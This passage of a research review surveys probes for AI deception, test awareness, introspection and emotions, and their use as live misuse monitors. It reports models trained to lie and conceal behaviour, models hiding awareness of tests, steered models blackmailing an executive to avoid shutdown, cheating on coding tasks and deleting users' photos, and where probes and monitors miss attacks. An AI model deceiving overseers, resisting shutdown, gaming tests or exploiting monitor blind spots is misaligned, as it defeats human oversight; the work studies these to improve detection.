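Training on dialogues clearly helped the probes detect misleading answers and reduced false alarms. The reason is less clear, because many of the misleading answers don't really answer the question, and the probes may have reacted to that. If so, they might miss subtler evasions. The models also read these answers rather than choosing them, so the experiment shows how the probes respond to misleading text but not whether they can detect an intention to mislead.

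Smith and colleagues suggested that a detector of known falsehoods could catch all strategic deception, which Berger disputes. They did, however, imagine combining the detector with follow-up questions. A lawyer who had asked Bronston directly about his personal accounts would have forced him to either confess or lie, but it is hard for a developer to know what to ask.

### Lies the model learned in training

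In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study for Anthropic's fellowship programme, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on models' own lies, which should help if detectors fail because they learn from artificial ones. They put open models in 12 situations that encouraged lying, such as one in which a chess program would be deleted if it played too well, and collected about 200,000 examples. They then trained Gemma-3 models to read a transcript and answer whether they had lied in it.

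The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data. On other kinds it was only about 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model without any special training. These detectors were whole language models, not linear probes, so simple readouts aren't the only detectors that fail to transfer. Detectors seemed to transfer between similar situations. One trained on models denying that they could draw pictures with text characters also worked on the chess lies, but detectors trained on lies about facts did not transfer to role-play.

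The labels may again be part of the problem. When Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 check them with full information about each case, about a quarter of the labels changed. Some models may also have been unable to report what they had done. For example, a model that follows a hint to the wrong answer and then makes up a justification may have no access to the real cause of its answer. More encouragingly, Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, recognised its own lies with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 when simply asked.

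In the widest comparison, Cooney and colleagues first tested detectors on 31 open models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. The prompts encouraged the models to lie about trivia they could answer correctly. The researchers then trained 13 "model organisms", the term for models that have deliberately been given a flaw. Each behaves in some hidden way and denies it. One, for instance, treats every user as a woman but claims not to know the user's gender. When asked to translate "I was very pleased" into French, it uses the feminine form.

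The four detectors were:

- an instruction-pair probe like the one Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used;
- a follow-up probe, which reads the activations as the model answers "did you lie?";
- a classifier that uses the model's yes-or-no answers to 50 unrelated questions;
- a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, that reads the whole transcript, including the model's written reasoning.

The table reports median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies correctly labeled as lies and the share of honest answers correctly labeled as honest. Guessing gives 0.5.

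| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

On prompted lies, all four detectors tended to do better with more capable models. On trained lies, only the judge still performed well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But Cooney and colleagues kept only lies where the model's written reasoning revealed what it believed, and the judge could read that reasoning. Lies would be harder for the judge to detect if the model concealed its thinking.

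The instruction-pair probe ranked trained lies fairly well but classified them hardly better than chance, which suggests that the threshold set on ordinary chat was wrong for them. An auditor could correct it using known lies from the same model, but seldom has any. The instruction-pair probe still did no better than chance when a prompt, rather than training, made a model hide what it knew about the user's gender, so it seems unable to detect this kind of lie at all. The follow-up probe scored 0.85 in that case, so it probably lost its accuracy on the trained lies because of the training.

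### What do better probes recover?

Natarajan and colleagues fitted 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B and found that the choice of instruction pair accounted for 70.6 per cent of the variation in the probes' performance. They then wrote pairs for particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure. The best of these pairs for each dataset raised the AUROC above that of the standard pair by an average of 0.108 across ten datasets. On one dataset of lies told under pressure, it rose from 0.374 to 0.697. These gains are somewhat overstated, because Natarajan and colleagues picked the best probe for each dataset by its results on that same dataset. When Cooney and colleagues tried more varied instruction pairs from that work on their own prompted lies, the median balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

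Another approach discards the parts of the activations that are specific to the training examples. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, a language model reviews examples for each main direction of variation in the activations and selects the directions that seem to concern deception in general. A probe restricted to these directions closed 78 per cent of the gap to a probe trained directly on the insider-trading scenario, but only 25 per cent of the corresponding gap for deliberate underperformance.

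High scores can overstate what a probe detects. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about one subject (geography, science or history) recognised lies about the others with an AUROC of 1.000, but the paper warns that it may have learned the template in which the lies were written. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for detecting when Gemini, acting as an agent, falsified something. At a cut-off that flagged 2 per cent of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8 per cent of these cases, and at 1 per cent it caught only 18.9 per cent. The activations came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the records of Gemini's actions, so the probe may be a useful monitor but can't have measured Gemini's intentions.

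The research organisation FAR.AI argues for continuing this work in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026). A judge that reads only text can't find a secret that never affects the text. But a model probably needs an internal representation of the truth it is hiding if it is to keep its story consistent and deceive only when it won't be caught. FAR.AI also thinks that models would struggle to hide such representations from a probe, because suppressing them tends to damage the model's abilities. This is a good reason to expect that there is something to detect, but a probe could still miss it, and FAR.AI accepts that nobody yet knows how to be confident that a probe will work on new kinds of deception.

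### Does the probe detect a test or the look of a test?

Developers used to detect test awareness mainly by reading models' written reasoning for remarks that a scenario looked artificial, but this evidence is becoming less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, when asked after an interaction whether it had been in a test, recognised 45.5 per cent of the tests, compared with 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.5. But without being asked, Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested in only 2.3 per cent of cases, compared with 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5.

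Probes for test awareness are usually trained on benchmark questions and ordinary user requests. The two differ in layout as well as purpose, since most benchmark questions have a rigid layout, often with four lettered options. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) rewrote ordinary requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems and gave them to Llama-3.1-8B. The probe classified 94.5 per cent of them as tests. When Devbunova rewrote the requests in formal academic language but kept their layout, the probe classified almost none as tests. The probe had therefore mostly learned to detect layout, which is a nuisance attribute.

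Devbunova then trained a probe on examples in which layout and purpose were unrelated. It misclassified only 7.2 per cent of the rewritten requests and recognised every conversational test item. This is an improvement, but the conversational items all came from one dataset and the ordinary requests from another, so the new probe may partly distinguish the sources. Neither probe classified any prompts from two well-known safety benchmarks as tests, although a developer would especially want to know whether a model recognises those. Noël's experiments give another reason for caution, because the direction for "this is a test" changed with the wording of the prompts.

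### A model that marks the tests it recognises

To check a probe for unspoken awareness, researchers need to know when a model has recognised a test without mentioning it. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, published in November, trained a model to reveal this in code:

1. They wrote about 164,000 fictional documents describing a family of models that put the symbol § in their answers whenever they believe they are in a test.
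2. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on these documents, so that it would learn the habit when told that it belonged to this family.
3. They trained it further to keep the symbol in its answers but stop discussing tests in its reasoning.

The model's use of the symbol depended strongly on what it was told about its situation. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the model used the symbol in 5.0 per cent of answers normally and in 94.3 per cent when the instructions described the interaction as an evaluation. When the model was told that the interaction wasn't an evaluation, the rate fell below 1 per cent on every dataset in that comparison.

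Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the symbol from activations before it appeared. They tested ten probes, all fitted to the original Qwen model, which had never learned what the symbol meant. The table gives AUROCs from just before the model began its reasoning, for the best probe overall and for the direction that worked best for steering.

| Dataset | Best probe | Best steering direction |
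|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user requests) | 0.794 | 0.477 |
| BBH (reasoning questions) | 0.850 | 0.931 |
| EvalAwareBench (test-awareness items) | 0.512 | 0.494 |
| Triggers (test-awareness items) | 0.527 | 0.443 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.485 |

The BBH figures deserve little weight because every BBH prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. Without BBH, the best probe's median falls to 0.527. Two other methods of reading the activations, one of them an activation oracle, reached medians of 0.717 and 0.632 across the four datasets.

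As in earlier experiments, a direction that controls a behaviour can predict poorly when the behaviour occurs. The steering direction predicted the symbol no better than guessing on three of the four datasets, yet adding it to the activations raised the symbol's rate on HarmBench from 5.0 to 40.8 per cent, and steering the other way lowered it to 0.2 per cent.

These results come from one model. The probes were also at a disadvantage because they were fitted before the extra training, and a developer could avoid this by fitting them to the finished model. The symbol is also an imperfect label. It appeared in 99.7 per cent of answers to MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, so it mostly tracks questions that look like an exam. It was slightly less common where the original model had remarked that someone seemed to be testing its intentions, which is the kind of awareness that matters most for safety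 tests. Still, the probes were unreliable even though Donnelly and colleagues chose what they considered an easy case, with conspicuous cues.

### How developers use these features

Anthropic describes such readings in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) covered probing for test awareness and suppressing it. For the Opus 4.6 card, published in February 2026, Anthropic reran its automated behaviour audits with the internal representations of test awareness suppressed and estimated how often the model recognised a test without saying so. Suppression is a sensible check because, if a model still behaves well after it stops recognising tests, its good behaviour probably didn't depend on recognising them.

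According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a third-party summary of the model card for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, internal readings suggested that the model was aware of being tested, without saying so, in about 29 per cent of test transcripts. When Anthropic steered against this awareness, the model cooperated more with misuse and harmful instructions, but deception and power-seeking changed little. Its overall rate of misaligned behaviour still stayed below that of earlier, unsteered models. The tests had therefore somewhat overstated the model's safety, but it was apparently still safer than its predecessors.

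This inference depends on how well the steering suppresses awareness. In Donnelly and colleagues' experiment, steering towards ordinary use nearly eliminated the symbol on HarmBench but only reduced it from 99.9 to 79.1 per cent on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. A developer who saw unchanged behaviour after such partial suppression might wrongly conclude that awareness made no difference. If behaviour gets worse, the steering may have damaged the model in a way unrelated to awareness. Comparing it with steering of the same strength in random directions would help rule that out.

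The summary also suggests that behaviour in the remaining 71 per cent of transcripts is a more reliable signal, which is reasonable only if the readings miss few cases. One of the ten probes that Donnelly and colleagues tested followed a recipe from a 2026 Anthropic system card, and it did little better than guessing. They applied it to a different model, so Anthropic's own readings may well be better, but the result is a reason to ask for evidence of that.

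Later system cards describe test awareness as common. Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish tests from real use, although Anthropic reported in June 2026 that this had so far had only modest effects on behaviour. In the Claude Mythos 5 card, also from June, Anthropic used interpretability to examine reckless actions and concluded that the model was aware that some of them were transgressive as it took them. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that the card underestimates test awareness. It adds that the evaluating models come largely from the same family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

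### Which decisions can the readings support?

Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong hope for lie detectors. The weak hope is that detectors add something useful to an audit, even if they only detect something that tends to accompany lying. The strong hope is that detectors justify confident statements about a model's beliefs, such as a less than 5 per cent chance that the model believes it has a certain goal. Cooney and colleagues consider the weak hope plausible and the strong one far from achievable.

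A high score from a deception probe gives a developer good reason to investigate further, even if it doesn't prove that the model lied. The developer can read the transcript, ask follow-up questions and repeat the scenario with small changes. False alarms take some staff time, which is acceptable if there aren't too many. The developer should also check some transcripts with low scores, since the probes miss many lies.

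A high test-awareness reading can justify giving less weight to a model's good behaviour if checks have shown that the probe isn't just detecting the test's layout or wording, and especially if suppressing awareness makes the behaviour worse. A low reading doesn't show that the model took the test for real use. A high reading doesn't excuse bad behaviour either, because a model that does harm when it thinks nobody can get hurt might mistake real use for a test. Making the test more realistic and running it again is usually better than adjusting its result by a probe score.

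A high deception score on an important question, such as whether the model has sabotaged its own safety tests, can justify delaying a release while the developer investigates. The score can't by itself establish that the model is deceptive, so a decision to withhold the model for good would need support from its behaviour or its written reasoning. Low scores don't prove that a model is honest, because the probes missed many trained lies. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", and its August 2026 risk report attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

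## When does an internal state support what a model says about what it knows or feels?

Language models learn from text in which people describe their own doubts and feelings. A model asked whether it is sure of an answer, or how it feels, could therefore give the same reply whatever its internal state. Researchers can use probes and interventions to compare what a model says about itself with the state it describes.

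### Wrong answers that a probe can recognise

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, fitted linear probes to predict whether a model's own answer was right. How well the probes worked depended on which token's activations they used. When Mistral-7B answered trivia questions, a probe on the last token of the reply had an AUROC of 0.71. A probe on the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut, had an AUROC of 0.85.

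The table compares this probe with two simpler methods, which are asking the model whether its answer is true and using the probability the model gave to the words of its answer. All figures are AUROCs for telling right answers from wrong ones.

| Model | Questions | Asking the model | Word probabilities | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Trivia | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B | Mathematics | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
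| Llama 3 8B | Trivia | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 8B | Mathematics | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

The probe did best throughout, but it had been trained on labelled answers to similar questions. The model had no such training in judging its own answers.

Orgad and colleagues then had the model answer each question 30 times and used the probe to choose among the answers. This improved accuracy on all three tasks. Accuracy changed little on questions the model usually got right, but rose by 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of questions where it was usually wrong or gave no answer consistently. The activations evidently carried information about correctness that the model didn't fully use when answering normally. Gekhman and colleagues later formally defined this "hidden knowledge" and studied its extent.

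The probes transferred poorly between tasks. Across ten datasets, most scores were above 0.5, but Orgad and colleagues counted a reversed ranking as a success, so no score could fall below 0.5. Word probabilities usually did about as well as a transferred probe. The probes transferred better between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Mendozza and Søgaard's truth probes likewise needed diverse training data to work across subjects.

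A developer who wants a model to withhold doubtful answers would therefore need to fit the probe to the kind of question its users ask. Even then, the probe would probably catch guesses more reliably than errors the model makes consistently. Probes could predict from the activations for a single answer that the model would give many different answers if asked repeatedly (AUROC 0.84 to 0.90), but they were much worse at predicting that it would keep giving the same wrong answer (0.59 to 0.67).

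### What a grounded self-report needs

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; an Anthropic study that first appeared in 2025) sets out conditions for taking a model's self-description seriously. The description must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the internal state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different description. Accuracy alone isn't enough, since a model may correctly call itself a transformer only because it learned the phrase in training.

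Finally, the influence must not pass through the model's own visible text. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a case that fails this condition. After writing a sentence, a model could identify its own sampling temperature, which controls how random its word choice is, but a different model could work out the temperature from the same prompt and sentence. Similarly, in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found that simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as models at predicting labels derived from the models' own activations.

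Lindsey adds the stricter condition that the model must register its state before putting it into words. If researchers stimulate the concept of love and ask a model what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about" and then say "love" only because the stimulation made that word the most likely one to come next.

### Injecting a known concept

To test these conditions, Lindsey needed to know what was in the model's activations, and so put something there:

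1. Ask the model to "Tell me about bread", save the activations just before its reply, and subtract the average for other words. This gives a direction for bread.
2. Tell the model that researchers can inject thoughts into its activations and will do so on some trials.
3. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about. Meanwhile, add the bread direction at one layer, or add nothing as a control.
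4. Count a success only if the reply is coherent, claims a detection before mentioning the concept, and names it correctly.

The prompt is the same with and without the injection, so the model can't get the answer from the prompt. The fourth step excludes cases where the model infers the answer from having already started to write about bread.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials, and it reported no injected thoughts in 100 control trials. Injection didn't make it say "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose answer was "no". But the ability depended heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey left out the explanation and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested it had noticed the concept.

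In another experiment, Lindsey forced the model to reply with a random word and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey injected the matching concept into the activations before the forced word, the model more often claimed that it had intended the word, and made up a reason. Injecting the concept after the word had no similar effect. The claim was false even though it depended on an earlier internal state, as a grounded report should.

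### Noticing that something is odd

Other researchers have reproduced the basic result in open models. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into two large open models. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B claimed to detect a thought on up to 54 per cent of trials and Llama 3.1 405B on up to 32 per cent. Neither model did so on control trials, but there were only 30 and 50 of these, so false alarm rates of a few per cent remain possible.

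The models were much worse at naming the thought, with at most 14 per cent of trials correct. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 75 per cent of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is. Some of the claimed detections may not reflect detection of anything unusual. At one strong setting, injection also led Qwen to claim 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands, although it claimed injected thoughts more often.

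*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces the detections in Gemma-3-27B to features that respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress other features that make the model answer "no" by default. Before it was trained to be an assistant, the model claimed a detection on about 42 per cent of control trials and no more often on real ones. Removing the refusal direction from the assistant model raised correct detections from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and false alarms from 0 to 7.3 per cent. A model's denial may therefore partly reflect how its developer trained it to talk about itself.

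In smaller models, apparent detection of an injection can be an artefact. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) and *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) report that injection raised the probability of "yes" for all questions, including whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. This shift accounted for all of the apparent detection. It doesn't explain Opus 4.1's results, because Lindsey checked for it.

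Singh and colleagues raise an objection that also applies to larger models. They added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injected thought on these trials. They still couldn't tell a manipulated prompt from an injection when "the prompt was manipulated" was offered as a third option. The models seem to have been detecting oddity in general, although the question was about their activations. One could argue that their reports weren't entirely wrong, since such a prompt does put a model into an unusual state.

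Even a model that separated the two cases might not be examining itself in any rich sense. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. Its reports would be accurate and would depend on the state directly, not through the text. They argue that showing a model examines itself requires evidence about how it produces its reports. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes testing whether a decision and the model's report about it share internal computation.

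In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) injected a direction into one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which one they had altered. Early in training, a probe found the sentence 98.3 per cent of the time, while the model's answers were no better than guessing (11.1 per cent). By the end of its basic training, the model was right 89.6 per cent of the time, but only 37.7 per cent if the injection came six layers later. A probe could find the sentence 37.2 per cent of the time even in a network with random weights. Injections evidently leave traces that are easy to detect, so a model that learns to report injections may still be unable to report how it reached an ordinary decision.

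### Emotion features and what they do

Nobody can check a claimed feeling the way Lindsey could check an injected word. It helps to separate three claims: that the model represents an emotion, that the representation shapes its behaviour, and that the model feels something.

The evidence for the first two is fairly strong. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, then averaged its activations over each emotion's stories to find a direction for that emotion. The directions responded to meaning as well as wording. For example, when a user mentioned taking a painkiller, how strongly they were active varied with the dose.

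In one test, the model learns that it is about to be shut down and that it could blackmail the executive responsible. Adding the "desperate" direction at 5 per cent of the activations' usual size made it blackmail him in 72 per cent of trials, while adding "calm" reduced this to zero. In another test, the model could pass programming tasks only by cheating. The rate of cheating rose from about 5 per cent with strong steering against desperation to about 70 per cent with strong steering towards it. In one example, the steered model cheated without showing any sign of desperation in what it wrote.

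Some evidence suggests that the feature also matters without steering. In one transcript, it became more active as the model's attempts at a programming task failed. The unsteered model cheated on that task 30 per cent of the time, and steering against desperation reduced this to zero. But the same features are also active for the emotions of users and fictional characters, and Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting emotional state in the assistant. An active "desperate" feature may therefore just mean that the model is processing text about somebody desperate.

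In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a state that concerns the model itself. In 25 open models, they found a direction that separated descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other controls. They report that it responded to harm aimed at the model but not to a user's suffering. They also offered fine-tuned Qwen models buttons that would delete the user's photos, another model's weights or the model's own weights. When they added the pain direction, the models pressed the buttons in 51 to 94 per cent of trials, compared with 0 to 5 per cent without it.

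"Pain" may be too specific a name for this direction. In Ferrara's (2026) tests, the direction made models write about being guilty or worthless, and none of the 160 completions used a word for physical pain. The paper, *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, also confirmed the difference between harm to the model and harm to others in some early and middle layers, but measurements in late layers contradicted it.

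### Do models report these states?

Ferrara added the pain direction to a model's activations during a neutral task, then asked the model whether anything had changed. The possible answers were pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push and nothing. As a control, the model also answered after reading the same transcript with nothing added to its activations. If it named pain equally often in both conditions, it could have inferred the answer from the text it wrote while the direction was added.

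The models almost never named the pain. Qwen2.5-32B never did in 2,880 steered trials, although the same direction made it choose, at least 80 per cent of the time, to delete a user's photographs instead of turning on a desk lamp. Keeping the direction active while the model answered, at about the strength that Tagliabue and colleagues used, hardly made it more likely to name pain. Yet a probe could distinguish pain from sadness with 98 to 100 per cent accuracy just before the report.

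Ferrara then trained the smaller models to report the state, using transcripts whose text was identical regardless of the injection. The models reported it correctly on every held-out task, so the information had been available to them before this training, but they hadn't learned to report it. Such a trained report meets all three basic conditions, but it works much like a probe that outputs a word. The reporting also generalized poorly to states that weren't in the training.

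Models readily rate their mood when asked, and developers ask them to in some welfare assessments. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, had eight models rate how happy, interested, focused and impulsive they were from 0 to 9, and compared the ratings with probe scores for the same states. Over ten turns of conversation, the happiness ratings rose while the probe scores fell. Even where ratings and probe scores were clearly related, probe scores taken before the question explained only 2 per cent of the variation in the ratings, while scores taken as the model began to answer explained 13.6 per cent.

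Asking for a rating shifted the activations, and asking about the length of the previous reply shifted them just as much. Steering along a probe's direction usually moved the rating as expected, so the ratings do depend on something internal. But a rating was more closely related to its own probe than to any of the other three in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state. A rating can therefore depend on a model's internal state and still be a poor measure of the model's state before the question.

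### From function to feeling

None of these experiments establishes the third claim, that a model feels something. Sofroniew and colleagues call their finding "functional emotions" and say that it doesn't imply subjective experience. They also argue that the emotions matter even if the model is only simulating a character, because that character carries out the tasks. This is a good reason to study the features for safety, but a sceptic about feelings can accept it, since a novelist can also represent a character's desperation and let it drive the plot without being desperate.

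Tagliabue and colleagues do see relevance to model welfare. People generally regard pain as enough to make a human or an animal deserve protection, so a state that worked like pain in a model would bear on whether the model deserves protection too. They leave open whether the state would also have to be conscious. Others doubt that the direction reflects the model's own condition at all. Ferrara cites a public release arguing that it only tracks the topic of pain.

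The disagreement also depends on what pain is. If pain is essentially a feeling, then a model's behaviour is at best indirect evidence of it. Some philosophers instead think of pain as a command to protect part of the body, which makes its function more important. But the steered models did not protect themselves. Some chose to delete their own weights, and they pressed harmful buttons even when doing so offered no relief. Tagliabue and colleagues themselves think the direction mainly disrupts harm avoidance, which pain does not normally do.

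## When is it enough that a readout predicts well?

Predicting well can be enough when a probe is used as an alarm. A company that wants to know which chatbot requests deserve a closer look needs to know how often its probe will be right on the requests the chatbot will receive. It may not need proof that the probe reads "harmful intent", or that the chatbot uses that feature. People rely on smoke alarms in the same way. A smoke alarm detects particles in the air, so burnt toast sets it off and a fire that gives off little smoke may not. People use it anyway because it catches most fires early and a false alarm takes up only a few minutes.

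A score has predictive validity if it predicts the outcome its users care about. The pragmatic position is that this is enough to use the score as an alarm, even if it lacks construct validity, that is, even if it measures something other than the concept it is named after.

### What an error rate means when bad cases are rare

Suppose a probe catches 95 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones, and one request in a thousand is harmful. Of 100,000 requests, 100 are harmful, and the probe flags 95 of them. It also flags 1 per cent of the 99,900 harmless requests, which is 999. Only 95 of the 1,094 flagged requests, or about 9 per cent, are harmful.

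If r is the share of requests that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

d·r / (d·r + f·(1 − r))

Catching every harmful request would raise the share of the probe's alarms that are correct only from 8.7 to 9.1 per cent. Reducing false alarms to 0.1 per cent of harmless requests would raise it to 49 per cent. If harmful requests were ten times rarer, fewer than 1 per cent of the original probe's alarms would be correct.

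False alarms also accumulate when a probe checks the same task repeatedly. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives the example of a monitor with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate per check. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a harmless task is 40 per cent after ten checks (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40) and 64 per cent after twenty. This matters for AI agents, which may take dozens of steps to finish a task.

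### What happens after the alarm

Whether it is acceptable for only 9 per cent of alarms to be correct depends on what the company does in response. The probe in the example raises about 10.5 false alarms for each harmful request it catches. Acting on every alarm is worthwhile only if stopping a harmful request does more than 10.5 times as much good as responding to a false alarm does harm. A second check that takes a few seconds of computer time easily meets this condition. Permanently closing the customer's account probably doesn't, because the company would punish up to 999 innocent customers.

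If a more careful reviewer examines the 1,094 flagged requests and confirms 90 per cent of the harmful ones and 1 per cent of the harmless ones, about 86 harmful and 10 harmless requests remain. About 90 per cent of the final alarms are then right, although the reviewer examined only about 1 per cent of the traffic. In practice the reviewer would probably make more mistakes than this, because the harmless requests that reach the reviewer are the ones that look most harmful. The reviewer also never sees the five harmful requests that the probe missed, so the probe needs to miss few harmful requests, even if it raises many false alarms.

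OpenAI uses probes in this way to monitor its own models. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the probes run on every token the monitored models generate and pass possible problems to a series of automated investigators, each using more compute than the last. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages staff, who should pause the activity unless they can rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. A pause is fairly easy to reverse, so it makes sense to pause without proof. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much compute as running the monitored models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) calls the probes "Layer 0", with three automated layers and a human response above them.

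Operators also have to decide whether a request should continue or stop when a probe doesn't return a result in time. Khatri (2026), in *Undercurrent*, describes software for running probes on live models that offers both options. Continuing suits a quality check, while stopping suits a safety check where an unchecked answer would be worse than an interrupted one.

### Probes on live traffic

Developers use probes mainly because they need little extra computation, since they reuse activations that the model computes anyway. Using a separate language model to check every exchange takes much more. Anthropic's text classifiers added 23.7 per cent to the computation needed to run the model, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that linear probes performed about as well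 as a separate classifier 2 per cent of the model's size, with almost no extra computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later production system that uses a linear probe as its first stage.

Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports error rates for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. It compares many probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash with language models that read the same requests. In the table, the linear probe averages its score over all the tokens in a request. The selected probe computes weighted averages over stretches of ten tokens and takes the highest. All figures are percentages.

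| Requests | Error | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding, short | False alarm | 1.05 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Ordinary coding, very long | False alarm | 0.5 | 1.23 | 0.7 |
| Legitimate security questions, short | False alarm | 11.41 | 6.71 | 14.09 |
| Attacks, short | Miss | 13.69 | 8.58 | 8.58 |
| Attacks, very long | Miss | 99.13 | 3.03 | 6.06 |
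| Attacks built up over several turns | Miss | 63.32 | 26.25 | 13.51 |
| Attacks with known jailbreaks | Miss | 70.48 | 2.41 | 8.74 |
| Attacks rewritten as part of a story | Miss | 47.56 | 42.46 | 20.65 |

The selected probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model judge. To compare the methods, Kramár and colleagues weighted a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack and 25 times as heavily as a false alarm on a legitimate security question. By this measure, the selected probe had an error of 2.64 per cent, compared with 2.04 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A combined system, in which Flash judged only the requests the probe was unsure about, had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the uncertainty ranges were wide. A developer more worried about missed attacks than about false alarms would choose different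 weights and might prefer a different probe.

Google has since deployed probes based on this work in Gemini. They don't reliably stop determined attackers, since the selected probe missed 42 per cent of attacks rewritten as stories.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports stronger results from the company Reflection AI. The researchers divided long agent sessions into chunks, had a language model label each chunk as harmful or harmless, and trained a probe, a small recurrent network, on over a million labelled chunks. With a threshold meant to flag at most 5 per cent of harmless sessions, the probe caught 93.1 per cent of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7 per cent for the language model Kimi K3. In one session, a user presented the destruction of a company's billing records as a routine clean-up, and only the probe flagged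 it. Running the probe on an extra processor reduced the monitored model's output speed by 0.6 per cent.

At that threshold, the probe flagged 5.44 per cent of the harmless sessions in the main test but only 0.56 per cent of ordinary coding sessions from another source. A probe's error rate therefore depends on the cases it is tested on. Language-model judges flagged at most 0.09 per cent of the coding sessions, though they assessed whole sessions rather than every token. Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had succeeded against the model. The probe would have reduced the attack success rate from 8.27 to 0.56 per cent, but the attacker could not adapt to it.

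### A good ranking can hide a poor alarm

AUROC counts every pair of a harmful and a harmless case equally. But the performance of an alarm with a low false-alarm rate depends only on whether harmful cases score higher than the few highest-scoring harmless ones. Gao used AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which an attacker hides instructions in the information an agent receives, to test how much this difference matters. The probes read the agent's activations just after it received the hidden instructions and predicted whether it would carry them out.

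One probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5 per cent, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker at least once in ten attempts. Another probe had a false alarm rate of 18.7 per cent at a threshold meant to give 10 per cent. Chance would produce an excess that large less than 0.2 per cent of the time, so the test cases probably differed from those used to set the threshold.

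Setting a threshold also takes more data than developers might expect. Suppose a developer sets it at the highest score among m harmless cases. If none of those cases came from the top 5 per cent of harmless scores, more than 5 per cent of future harmless cases will score above the threshold. The probability of this is 0.95ᵐ, which falls below 5 per cent only when m reaches 59. The cases must be independent, so ten attempts at the same task count as one. For another set of tasks, Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases, so set no threshold.

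### Better predictions or a readout that people can inspect?

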